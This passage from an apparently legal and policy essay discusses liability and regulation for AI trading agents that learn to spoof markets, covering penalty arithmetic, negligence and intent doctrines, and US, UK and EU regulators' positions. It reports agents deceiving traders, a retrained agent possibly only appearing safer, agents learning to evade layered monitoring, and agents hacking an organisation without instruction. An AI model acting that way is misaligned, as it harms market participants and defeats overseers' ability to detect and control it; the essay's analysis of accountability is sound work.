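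A fine on top of repayment could change this, but it would have to be large. Suppose that one agent in ten learns to spoof, and that a reliable test costs €50,000. Testing pays for itself only if a tenth of the expected loss from an untested spoofing agent exceeds €50,000. With a fine of *F* and a 50% chance of being caught, the condition is:

0.1 × (0.5 × *F* − 210,000) > 50,000

*F* must therefore be more than €1.42 million, over three times what the agent gained. A duty to test is easier to enforce, because a regulator can inspect firms and penalise those that skipped the test without waiting for an agent to spoof.

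Yesha Yadav argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent, negligence and strict liability all work badly for trading algorithms because the algorithms are unpredictable. Her article predates most of the experiments with learned agents, which have made some of the danger more predictable. That strengthens the case for a negligence standard for dangers researchers have already demonstrated, but does little for new behaviour.

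### Objective standards and borrowed intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a program. Since the program has no intentions, they suggest two substitutes for proving intent. The law could presume that the program intends the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of its actions. It could also require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program where a charge against a human would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

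The presumption would work badly for spoofing because, like a recklessness test, it would also catch honest market makers. It could be narrowed to cases where the program gains from an order only if the order isn't filled, but proving that would require the same counterfactual tests as before.

The second substitute is more useful. It compares a harmful program to a defectively designed product, which courts assess by weighing its risks against its benefits. In a spoofing case, an expert could ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. Byrd's final experiment gives a rough idea of how this might work. A penalty during training produced a profitable agent that looked much less like a spoofer. The court would also have to ask whether the new design was actually safer or only appeared to be.

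Ayres and Balkin anticipate the objection that objective standards discourage innocent conduct. They reply that this is a reason to protect human freedom, particularly freedom of speech, but that a program has no freedom to protect and can't be deterred from expressing itself. This is a good answer for the program, but the firm that owns it can be deterred, and if the firm quotes prices that other people rely on, those people will bear part of the cost. The same concern applies to any negligence standard, and the best response is to make the required tests clear rather than excusing firms that run none.

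The law could instead treat an agent's behaviour as intentional for a limited purpose. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when to do so, doctrine by doctrine. They separate this question from that of legal status, arguing that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to someone without making the system a legal person. A court could then accept that the agent placed its bids to mislead traders, and make the firm repay its gains. A fraud conviction would be much harder to justify this way, because the firm's employees would be convicted on the basis of a purpose that none of them had.

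According to Davis Polk, the firm's Joe Hall argues in the second article of his 2026 series that the whole structure of securities liability "rests on the ability to attribute conduct to human actors". In the final article, the firm says, he calls on Congress to legislate promptly instead of relying on the trial-and-error enforcement that regulators used for cryptocurrencies. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall discusses a later incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another organisation without human instruction. He asks how regulators could respond to something similar in the securities markets, and whether there is a substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

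LexBlog also suggests that Congress could address the question directly. Lawmakers acting now would be writing rules for cases that no court has examined, and might adopt a definition of an autonomous agent that soon goes out of date. But if Congress waits, the first cases will probably settle, as Igor Oystacher's did, and other firms will learn little about the law from them.

*The Agentic Regulator* relies more on monitoring than on liability. It proposes four layers of control: software beside each model that can block an order within milliseconds, firm-wide controls, agents run by regulators that look for patterns across many firms, and independent auditors. The regulators' agents could detect manipulation that no single firm could see because it is spread across several. But trading agents could still learn to evade their alerts, and someone must still be liable when all four layers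 fail.

### Where regulators stand in December 2026

Warner reintroduced the FAIRR Act with John Kennedy, a Republican, on 6 August 2026, and it was referred to the Senate banking committee (U.S. Senate, *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, 2026). The new bill may put more emphasis on supervision. According to PRIA's online summary, *FAIRR Act*, it would give the SEC 180 days to issue rules on testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI. It would also make clear that firms cannot avoid the securities laws by using AI. That provision might leave the scienter requirement in place, whereas the 2023 bill would have removed it.

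The SEC's enforcement staff have been concentrating on other kinds of AI-related fraud. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's head of enforcement named two to look for, using AI to deceive people on social media and failing to properly disclose a company's use of AI. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to explain the agency's view of agentic trading through retail brokers. Their concerns included market integrity and the accountability of AI developers.

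CFTC staff issued an advisory in December 2024 reminding registered firms that existing law applies to their use of AI. LexBlog points out that the advisory did not explain how the intent required for spoofing or manipulation would apply to an autonomous system. The agency has since created an Innovation Task Force, according to Ropes & Gray. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* covers the chairman's account of the agency's own use of AI. With better surveillance, the CFTC might have found the agent in March instead of May, but it would still have had to decide whom to charge.

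The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing framework. Its review of algorithmic trading controls that August found weaknesses at some firms, including in testing and in surveillance for market abuse. The FCA could therefore apply its rules on algorithms to the example firm straight away, but a court would later have to decide what a false signal means when it comes from a learned agent.

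In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned that AI could facilitate collusion or other manipulation without its human manager intending or knowing about it. It also warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Since 2018, the Bank's regulatory arm has expected the banks it supervises to control their trading algorithms through governance and testing.

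In 2026, ESMA published a briefing for national supervisors on how to apply the EU's existing rules on algorithmic trading. The AI Act does not list securities trading among its high-risk uses, so a firm whose agent learns to spoof will mainly be subject to the older rules on algorithmic trading and market abuse. EU law requires member states to provide criminal penalties for manipulation only when it is serious and someone commits it intentionally.
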